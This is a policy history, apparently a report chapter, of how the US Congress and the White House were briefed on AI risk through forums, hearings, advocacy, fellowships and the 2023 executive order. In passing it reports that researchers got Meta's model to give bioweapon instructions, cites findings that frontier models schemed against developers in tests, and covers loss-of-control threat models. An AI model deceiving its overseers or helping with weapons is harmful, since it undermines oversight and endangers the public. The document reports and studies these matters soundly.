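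A normal hearing has about three witnesses and limited time. According to Kiri Wagstaff's *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the forums brought together more than 20 experts at a time, with only senators and their staff allowed in. Wagstaff, a computer scientist from NASA, worked in Senator Mark Kelly's office during that period. Some sessions were smaller, such as the two held on November 1, whose official lists have 15 and 16 names. In all, more than 150 experts took part. The four organizers moderated the forums and invited all the other senators.

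The closed format annoyed some of those senators. Hawley skipped the first session and complained that the Senate was asking the world's biggest monopolists for advice and shutting out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying in private while senators could not question them.

The organizers wanted people who seldom met to challenge one another candidly. In its final report, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group described the forums as an addition to public hearings, not a replacement. The group also published the guest lists and links to the guests' written statements.

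The critics were right about the guest list for the first day. Of the 31 people on it, 15 worked for technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Altman, and three led unions. Later sessions were more mixed. The workforce session had four people from companies and five union representatives, a group that Leach's public hearings left out. The innovation session included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organized the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

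The forums' secrecy is harder to excuse. At the first one, a researcher told senators that his team had got Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon, with $800 and a few hours of work. The press soon reported the claim, and a senator repeated it at a public hearing six days later, but the public could not watch the original exchange. The claim mattered a great deal if it was true, but biologists would have needed to see the details to tell whether the instructions were useless or already available in a library.

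### The dispute over biological weapons

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, led a homeland security subcommittee with Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican. Their hearing on September 19, 2023, dealt directly with catastrophic misuse of AI, which Hassan thought Congress had neglected. The witnesses had reasoned disagreements about the subject.

Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, testified that AI could already help terrorists with attacks that would cause pandemics. He said that as models improved, a lone actor might be able to kill millions. He argued that knowledge was the last barrier, because living cells will make a virus, whereas someone who learns to make a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material.

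Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that the information barrier was already extremely low. If so, a chatbot adds little, and the government would do better to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Superintelligence, he said, did not exist and nobody really knew how to build it, so he wanted research and a monitoring system that would flag important developments. The White House had recommended something close to this in 2016, but nobody had funded it.

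Alstott told Hassan that RAND was running an experiment on the question, comparing teams that planned a biological attack with and without AI, but that he could not comment on interim results. In January 2024, RAND reported that the plans made with AI were not significantly more viable than those made without it. This supports Murdick's view of the 2023 models, but it can't show what later models would do, and Alstott was mainly concerned about the trend.

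Romney, among the most worried people in the room, said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI and that the testimony had not calmed him. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) records him saying that men of 76 like him, who could barely use a smartphone, were not going to work out how to regulate AI. He told the witnesses that he understood "about half" of their recommendations. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to draft a bill on the stages of AI development, and wanted to put someone in charge and let that person hire experts, as a chief executive would.

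Alstott said existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical software. But no part of the government, he said, had clear authority to stop someone from releasing a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested giving that authority to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or a new agency.

In April 2024 Romney joined senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in proposing a framework that covered only extreme risks, meaning AI that helps with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. Developers of the largest models would need a license before release. The framework left open who should be in charge, and its options included Commerce, Energy and a new agency. In December the senators introduced a bill that would have put a review office in Commerce. They called it the Preserving American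 Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which suggests they expected to win votes for a safety measure by presenting it as a way to keep the US ahead in AI. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

### The session on doomsday

In December 2023 the eighth forum covered "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the problem since 2000, submitted one of the starkest documents the Senate has received about AI.

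In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that AI would probably soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks and would not stop at the human level, just as chess programs had not. He wrote that developers grow modern systems by training rather than building them piece by piece, and that nobody can interpret the trillions of numbers inside. In his view, developers therefore had no reliable way to give such a system the right goals, and a system that was smarter than people and had different goals would get its way. He wrote that the most likely result was human extinction.

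Bourgon wanted an office with the power to license frontier models, a registry of advanced chips, and a coalition of countries that would not build AI smarter than people until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. He did not claim that the systems of 2023 were an existential threat. He had also found a flaw in the executive order that President Biden had signed a month earlier. The order clearly required developers to report the results of safety tests, but it was less clear that they had to run any, which gave them a reason to avoid tests that might produce bad results.

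The second step of Bourgon's argument is much better supported than the third. Amodei and Russell had also told senators that nobody understood how these models work, and few specialists would have disagreed. The third step, that a superhuman system would end up with goals fatal to humanity, is a prediction. Bourgon supported it with an analogy to the species that people have wiped out and with his institute's own assessment, but he offered no experimental evidence. An experiment would have been difficult to design in 2023 because the systems he feared did not exist.

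Bengio and Russell also attended, as did skeptics such as Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The written statements that senators had from that autumn contained incompatible policy recommendations. Bourgon wanted to stop development past a certain point, while Murdick, in his testimony to Hassan's subcommittee, wanted to watch for that point and adapt. In May, Montgomery had argued that the government should regulate uses of the technology and leave the technology itself alone, which would have ruled out both a license and a halt.

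### What survived in the roadmap

The four organizers published their conclusions in May 2024 as a policy roadmap, which covered the topic of the eighth forum under the heading "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The roadmap mentioned doomsday scenarios only briefly, in its introduction.

The senators' roadmap was firmer about funding innovation than about addressing risk. The senators adopted the National Security Commission on AI's target of $32 billion a year and asked appropriators to reach it as soon as possible, with emergency funds to fill the gap. They encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that failed industry standards. They asked committees to "consider" rules based on what a model can do, and to develop a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before release.

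The roadmap proposed neither licensing nor a new agency. Altman, Bengio, Russell, Blumenthal and Bourgon, an unusual group to find in agreement, had all supported some form of licensing. But the organizers had set out to identify areas of consensus, and that approach excludes whatever a determined minority opposes.

Several ideas from the warnings survived. The senators wanted money for the AI Safety Institute and for work on AI-enhanced chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They asked whether chips could have built-in security mechanisms, and when a model would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They also asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and write a policy based on those estimates. In 2016 the White House had concluded that such worries should have little influence on policy. Eight years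 later a bipartisan group in the Senate called the question open and wanted someone to work on it, but named no one and set no date.

The roadmap set out the Senate's conclusions four months before the last "Oversight of AI" hearing, held in September 2024. Witnesses at that hearing included people who had worked inside the industry, among them former OpenAI insiders Helen Toner and William Saunders. They were better placed than most witnesses to check what executives had told the Senate.

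### Why no law followed

Part of the answer is that AI belongs to no single committee, so the organizers handed their list back to many of them. Even a much smaller bill moved slowly, by Wagstaff's account, and a licensing system for the world's most valuable companies would have been harder to pass. She helped Kelly's office draft the smaller bill, which proposed a harmless campaign to teach consumers about AI, and then looked for a Republican partner. One office said that Kelly was not on the right committee. Another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Rounds eventually agreed to co-lead it, and they introduced it in July 2024. It returned in May 2025 as part of another bill, this time with no money attached, and two months later the Commerce Committee had still not acted on it.

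Most of the AI measures that passed in those two years were part of large bills that Congress had to pass anyway. Wagstaff lists a pilot program for aerial refueling, automation in Navy shipyards and better airport efficiency. None of the measures she lists deals with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In 2025 Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans posting real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. People had already suffered that harm and could describe it to senators.

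Disagreement among the experts also mattered. The roadmap noted that forum guests had proposed competing ways to decide which models need rules, some based on the amount of computing used and others on the model's purpose. Romney's remark about understanding half of the testimony suggests how hard it was for members to choose between them. Doubtful senators could also cite competition with China as a respectable reason to wait. The White House had secured voluntary commitments from companies in July 2023 and issued the executive order in October, which probably took some pressure off Congress. By 2025 a new administration was in office and the tone of hearings had changed.

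The Senate had reasonable grounds to wait on licensing, but they do not excuse the failure to require testing. The bioweapon evidence was preliminary, RAND's experiment found no significant effect, and the loss-of-control argument concerned machines that nobody had built. A licensing law written in 2023 might have locked in the wrong thresholds. Mandatory tests and reports would have produced the evidence that senators lacked, at much less cost to the companies, and Amodei, Marcus and Alstott had each asked for tests or outside evaluation before release.

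Of the four levels of engagement, the Senate clearly reached the level of inquiry on both misuse and loss of control. The roadmap and Romney's bill reached the level of use, because both turned what experts had told senators into official text. Of the two, only the roadmap touched on AGI, and it did so briefly. Congress made no commitment specific to frontier risk.

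## Outside briefings and funded fellows in congressional offices

In May and June 2023, around the time Sam Altman testified to the Senate, an advocate with little policy experience had 50 to 70 private meetings with congressional staffers about AI risk. Besides hearings, aides learn from visitors, courses, sponsored trips, and specialists who join an office for a year while an outside organization pays their salaries.

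The advocate was Akash, who worked on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He and hath discussed the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an interview on LessWrong, an online forum where many people fear advanced AI. The interview gives Akash's own account of the meetings.

### How the meetings came about

The Commerce Department had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, and Akash was helping to write the center's answer. He wanted to know how policymakers would react to one of its ideas, a licensing system for frontier AI. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, the vast majority of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, most were unsure, and one prominent person told him not to go. They worried that a clumsy advocate could damage other people's efforts.

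He sent a short mass email to aides who handled technology policy, and he doubts that any other subject would have drawn so many replies. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who hold middle and lower ranks in a member's office. A few were legislative directors, who rank just below the chief of staff.

The aides asked what a large language model was, how it differed from other AI, and how many companies were building frontier models. Akash had expected some of them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most had no settled view. Some told him they were quite worried about "SkyNet-like AIs" and were glad that other people were working on the problem, but they did not plan to work on it themselves. Akash came to think that treating an extinction risk as a reason to change one's own priorities is a habit of effective altruists, members of a movement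 that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard AI as a possible catastrophe.

Partway through the trip, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Akash, who had helped draft the statement, began to cite it in his introductions. He guesses that it had more than a hundred times the impact of many other things he does.

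He usually told aides that he was concerned with global security risks from advanced AI. Loss of control and superintelligence were on his list of threats, but he rarely dwelt on them, and he now thinks he should have. So an aide who left one of these meetings worried about AI risk may well have been thinking of terrorists rather than loss of control.

### What worked, and what readers doubted

Many aides asked whether he had a draft bill, but he didn't. The center's answer to the Commerce Department was more than 20 pages long. Halfway through, he started bringing a one-page summary, and he wished he had done so from the start. He also regretted not bringing business cards.

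About one in ten offices was considering introducing AI legislation or taking a leading part in someone else's. Akash was cautious about judging his own success. Staffers are supposed to be kind and would not tell a visitor he had wasted their time, so he looked at what they did afterwards. Some sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in total. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

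One reader, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, was astonished that Akash's original account never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that the weakest offices are the easiest to visit and that many aides are good at making visitors feel heard. The reader also said that repeating a message to an aide with a hundred priorities would not help much, since everyone else does the same. The reader agreed that people were unusually curious and open-minded at the time, but thought Congress would seriously consider a narrower range of ideas than Akash believed, partly because of US and Chinese military interest in AI.

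Akash agreed that committees matter a great deal. The reader had left domestic AI policy more than three years earlier, so some of these claims may have been out of date, but the point about committees holds up. Senator Mark Kelly's office found this with its consumer education bill. A visitor can fully persuade a legislative assistant without the relevant committee chair ever hearing about it.

Other readers discussed why advocates had so little to offer in 2023, when staffers knew little about AI and many of the experts had no bill to propose. One said that until recently AI governance researchers had very few requests to make of government, and knew of someone who was gaining influence in government but quit for that reason. Another thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had suddenly led officials to ask for proposals.

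Not every aide was receptive. According to a second-hand account of another advocate's meetings, one staffer said that the country just needed to innovate as much as possible, and that safety measures should not take priority if they got in the way.

### Demonstrations, a boot camp and a bigger office

Akash later helped draft legislation for the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had praised the Senate's July 2023 hearing. In February 2025 the group brought researchers from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and many staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments, according to the group's own press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*.

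A demonstration helps because most people have only seen AI do trivial things. But it is much better evidence for some risks than for others. Anyone can hear whether a cloned voice is convincing, but an aide who watches software design a virus can't tell whether the design would work. The group was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to legislate, but offered no evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

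Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) teaches congressional staff more systematically, in a three-day boot camp during the August recess. In 2023, 28 staffers attended, including aides to Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, according to the law firm Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). Others came from committees on commerce, foreign affairs and China.

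Stanford HAI's August 2026 program, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 15 sessions on subjects from chips and energy to hospitals and classrooms. Safe and robust AI, governance and AI agents each got an hour, and national security got 90 minutes. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at a dinner on "U.S.-led Innovation". The closing speakers included John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs Alphabet, Google's parent company. The institute's leaders told the aides that lasting American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research, much as university and industry witnesses had told senators in 2016.

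Google and Microsoft back the institute, according to *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project on the industry's ties to academics. That backing is a reason to look closely at the guest list, though the governance session also included Deborah Raji, who is known for auditing AI systems for bias. An aide whose only training was the boot camp would probably come away seeing safety as one AI issue among many, as most of Congress does.

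Anthropic could get meetings that Akash could not. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* reported in 2025 that Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, was about to spend a week with Amodei visiting House and Senate members, including party leaders and committee heads. The company also planned to double its Washington staff and open an office there in 2026. Clark told Axios that the speed of change was the hardest thing to communicate. He expected Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which had reached $5 billion, to be far larger in a year.

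In 2023 Anthropic privately briefed officials about biological weapons. The message Clark described in 2025 was mostly about scale and how AI products would affect industries, jobs and members' constituents. He also wanted Congress to make AI companies disclose how they assess and manage risk. An official might reasonably find the message hard to classify, because a warning that Anthropic's products will soon be everywhere also advertises them.

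### What goes on the handout

By 2026 some advocates had acted on the lesson that Akash learned halfway through his trip. *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, by Torres, provides materials for meetings with congressional offices. Its four-page handout covers who is warning about AI, how fast AI is improving, how existing systems have misbehaved and what the government could do. It includes the Center for AI Safety's statement and a policy framework based on the government's existing national security powers. The framework partly meets the demand for solutions, because offices do not have to imagine a new agency.

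A one-page card, the *Cheat Sheet*, is for the visitor's own use. It has a prepared answer for people who say that the danger sounds like science fiction, and reminds the visitor to build a relationship rather than deliver a pitch. It also lists numbers to mention:

- 97% of Americans agree that AI needs rules
- Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10–25%
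- more than 695 scientists and other notable people have signed the extinction statement

None of these numbers measures what an AI system can do. The poll does not show which rules people want, and the 10–25% figure is one man's judgment. Still, busy generalists have to rely on other people's opinions, and the list fairly summarizes who is worried. The incidents of misbehavior in the longer handout are better evidence, if the aide asks how each one happened. An incident could be a model deceiving its testers in an artificial exercise or a model deceiving a customer, and the two support different conclusions.

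### A comparison with Britain

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. They came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures in roughly equal numbers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

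She found that opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" gave her a burden of proof she lacked the standing to meet. So she handed parliamentarians the extinction statement and let them read the list of signatories. Some objected that technology bosses exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. She answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Another parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

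She often used a 2024 preprint from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, as evidence on loss of control. The preprint reported that frontier models could scheme against their developers' intentions in test settings. She recommends a video of under two minutes on the most interesting results, and often refers people to an article about the work in The Times. Research probably often spreads this way. A two-minute video can easily convey the claim that models can scheme, but it may leave out the conditions of the test.

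One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. That is a firmer outcome than Akash could report, partly because she asked each person for something specific. The figure comes from ControlAI itself and covers only people who had agreed to a meeting. British politicians may also find it easier to sign, since few frontier developers have their headquarters in Britain. The result doesn't show that one in three members of Congress would do the same.

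### Company trips and lobbying budgets

Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that a talk about the risks was a refreshing change. Congressional staff also hear a lot from industry.

Sludge, a news site that investigates money in politics, has reported on sponsored trips for congressional aides. In *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, David Moore (2025) used travel disclosures to identify trips in August 2025 to places such as Aspen and Silicon Valley for conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Donald Shaw (2026) reported that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other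 companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

Another group, IFC, has put staffers up at places like a five-star hotel in London. Twelve of its 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies such as OpenAI or for venture capital firms, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026). IFC releases little about what the staffers hear, so its trips are harder to judge than the boot camp, whose program is public.

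Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million in 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. The specialist AI companies are slowly catching up. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that their spending has risen steadily from quarter to quarter, and that Anthropic hired three new lobbying firms within a couple of months.

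These totals are a poor measure of lobbying about AI risk because Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, competition, taxes and much else. The figures leave out spending by pro-AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. They also don't show whether a company lobbied for or against rules, and Anthropic spent some of its money asking for them.

### Three ways to put expertise in an office

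A fellowship places an expert in a congressional office for most of a year or longer, usually at no cost to the office, while an aide who takes a trip hears from one for only a few days.

TechCongress is the oldest of the three main technology programs. It began with two fellows in January 2016, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016). By the end of 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, of whom 35 had become or were becoming full-time congressional staffers, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Another 15 started in 2026, in personal offices and committees of both chambers. The program places equal numbers of fellows with each party. Fellows write letters and memos, do research and help staff hearings.

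TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists cybersecurity, data privacy, export controls and energy, as well as AI, among the subjects the 2026 fellows cover. According to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, one 2025 fellow, a data scientist who had worked at Google, spent her term on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for the minority staff of the Senate homeland security committee. TechCongress states that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget and that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows serve.

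The Horizon Institute for Public Service is newer and deals mostly with AI and biotechnology. Its fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to possible host offices until they find a mutual match. Placements last one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000, according to "Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?" (2023), a *Chronicle of Philanthropy* interview with Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot. Zwetsloot wanted salaries low enough to deter people who would never accept government pay afterwards.

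Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and was training another 35, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Many fellows never work in Congress. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones in its 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others went to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, or think tanks such as RAND, which contributed to President Biden's AI order, and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

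Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, incubated the Horizon program and gave it almost $3 million to start. Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The sources of later money are less clear. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database page drawn from tax filings, shows about $10.9 million in 2024 from two organizations, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, which pass on money from donors whose names don't have to appear in the filings.

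The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior officials, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI policy work, thinks the shortage of technical people is worst on the right. Training existing staff avoids the objection that an outsider paid by a donor is drafting the law, though the foundation still chooses the teachers.

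### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) relayed the findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were organizing the closed forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

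Critics quoted by Politico feared that a network preoccupied with long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Open Philanthropy also had a financial link to the industry, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest.

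Zwetsloot answered that he had run the program independently from the start. He told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. His examples included auditing AI tools for fairness and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. He added that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' sharpest critics. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls. Some fellows have published essays attacking the apocalyptic view of AI.

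The payments and placements are well documented, and a voter could object to them whatever their effect, but it is harder to show that they changed policy. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (July 2023) named two permanent aides as the leaders of Young's AI work, so a fellow who joined that office would have had to persuade them first. The Senate roadmap of May 2024 left out licensing and made its firmest recommendations about funding innovation. If the fellows were meant to turn the Senate toward catastrophic risk, they did not get very far. But the roadmap did ask committees to assess the risks of AGI, which a fellow might have suggested.

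The Examiner found a closer match in export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support as a way to limit dangerous AI development in China. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions her work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Banks may not have needed the fellow's help, since senators of both parties were worrying about Chinese AI in 2016, six years before Horizon had any fellows.

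Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies were also helping to fund the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in Congress. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relayed the suspicion that Microsoft and Google were trying to control the regulatory discussion. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's grant database page *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Because money moves between the programs, the name of a fellow's program does not reliably show who is paying for the fellow.

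### How to tell influence from expertise

Influence and expertise are hard to separate because an office with nobody who understands AI will depend on whoever explains it. The aides Akash met were grateful for answers to very simple questions. A fellow could follow every rule and still determine which dangers the office discussed, by knowing about some and not others.

Horizon gives no instructions and does not screen applicants for ideology, but the program could still tilt an office toward concern about AI catastrophe, without anyone intending it, if people who already fear one are more likely to apply. Horizon advertises its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* on an effective altruism opportunities board, among other places. A survey of applicants' views before training, with separate results for those accepted and those rejected, would show whether this happens.

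Dates would also help. If Banks's office was already drafting chip legislation before the fellow arrived, the fellow probably contributed skill rather than setting the direction. Successive drafts of a bill would help more, because they could show who added a provision and whether a permanent aide asked for it. Offices seldom release drafts, but a former fellow and a former legislative director could each describe how the same bill developed.

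The most informative test would compare what offices worked on before, during and after a fellowship, using members with similar committee seats and voting records. If offices with Horizon fellows turned to catastrophic risk and those with TechCongress fellows did not, the sponsor or its choice of fellows would look important. If both groups only asked better questions and wrote more workable bills, expertise would be the better explanation. Fellows and offices choose each other, so a senator who already worries about pandemics may pick the biosecurity specialist. The best comparison group would therefore be offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one.

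Evidence that fellows are useful doesn't settle whether funding them gives donors influence in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who finished the program stayed in policy or public service. Retention would likely be high if the fellows were good at the work, but also if a donor had found an effective way to place sympathetic people in government.

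Not all fellows with technical training focus on catastrophic risk. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who advised on AI in the Senate, gave a talk about the experience that dealt largely with existing law, including consumer protection in financial services. In *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor*, she also looked for gaps that would need new legislation. One adviser is weak evidence, but her subject was the kind of immediate harm that the critics in Politico's reporting feared Congress would neglect.

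Congress could reduce its dependence on donors without waiting for any of this research. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are no long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise when it could hire people directly. Congress has taken some steps. TechCongress's *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) notes that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen used a defense bill to create a technology fellowship, modeled on TechCongress, that Congress runs jointly with the Defense Department.

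## The 2023 executive order and the agencies' own tests of AI models

On October 30, 2023, while senators were still meeting experts behind closed doors, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made developers of the largest AI models report to the government and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines. About a year later, the Commerce Department was testing new models before their release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the team that did the testing.

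### What persuaded the White House

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, ran the White House's work on AI after years of worrying about what social media did to children and politics. In the spring of 2023 he invited in Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up. They told him the new tools would soon exploit flaws in computer code in an instant and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed told Politico Magazine, in the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, that the meeting strengthened his belief that AI could shake the foundations of American life. Voice cloning kept him up at night. The White House worried about homemade biological weapons, he said, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do."

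Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, is an engineer who once led the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In March 2023 she showed Biden ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, as Levy (2024) recounts in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. They asked it about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, which let him judge the answers himself. They then had it explain the case to a first grader and write a legal brief and a song. Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it, Prabhakar recalled in another magazine profile, *Arati Prabhakar*.

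Biden kept asking questions about AI. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), his science council focused on AI at two meetings and his cabinet discussed it at two more. At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. Reed also said that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. A separate Fortune (2023) article credits the film with helping to inspire the order. Reed said only that if Biden had not been worried before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The film opened in July, months after Reed started work on AI, so it can't have started the effort.

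Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University specialist in AI and cybersecurity who became the White House special adviser on AI, had reasons closer to the researchers'. He told Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview six weeks after Biden left office, that while in the White House he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear". He expected something like AGI within a few years, probably during Trump's term. He had no ties to an AI company at the time, though AlterNet reports that he now advises Anthropic.

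Officials also saw a demonstration of biological risk. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube into the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

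The box was good evidence that a chatbot could name the ingredients and that a person could obtain them. But Casagrande was an expert who could recognize a correct recipe, and a novice might find assembly the hard part. Nobody in the room could have judged that from the tubes, and RAND's comparison of attack plans made with and without AI did not settle it either.

### Promises from the companies

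In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office turned their answers into a document. On July 21 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments, and eight more joined in September.

The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to steal the model. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, publish what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

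Some critics rightly called the promises toothless, since no company faced a penalty for breaking its word or had to show the government its full test results. Officials answered, also rightly, that the promises were what was possible in a month. Prabhakar said that more was coming "fast", according to the headline of Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023). That August the White House also organized a test of AI systems at DefCon, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

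Buchanan told Klein that once the companies had promised to test their models, the White House required the few leading ones to share the results. He called this the closest the administration came to regulation. The companies had not known it was coming, he said, and not all of them were thrilled. He thought this disproved the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. It does count against the idea that the companies asked for this particular rule. But he also said that some chief executives estimated that complying would take one day of an employee's work, so they had little reason to fight it.

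Buchanan said the companies seldom lobbied him for individual policies. They wanted help getting electricity, and they told him that powerful AI was coming sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready. Such a warning can shape policy more than a request for a specific provision, because it affects how soon everyone else thinks they have to act.

### RAND and the drafting

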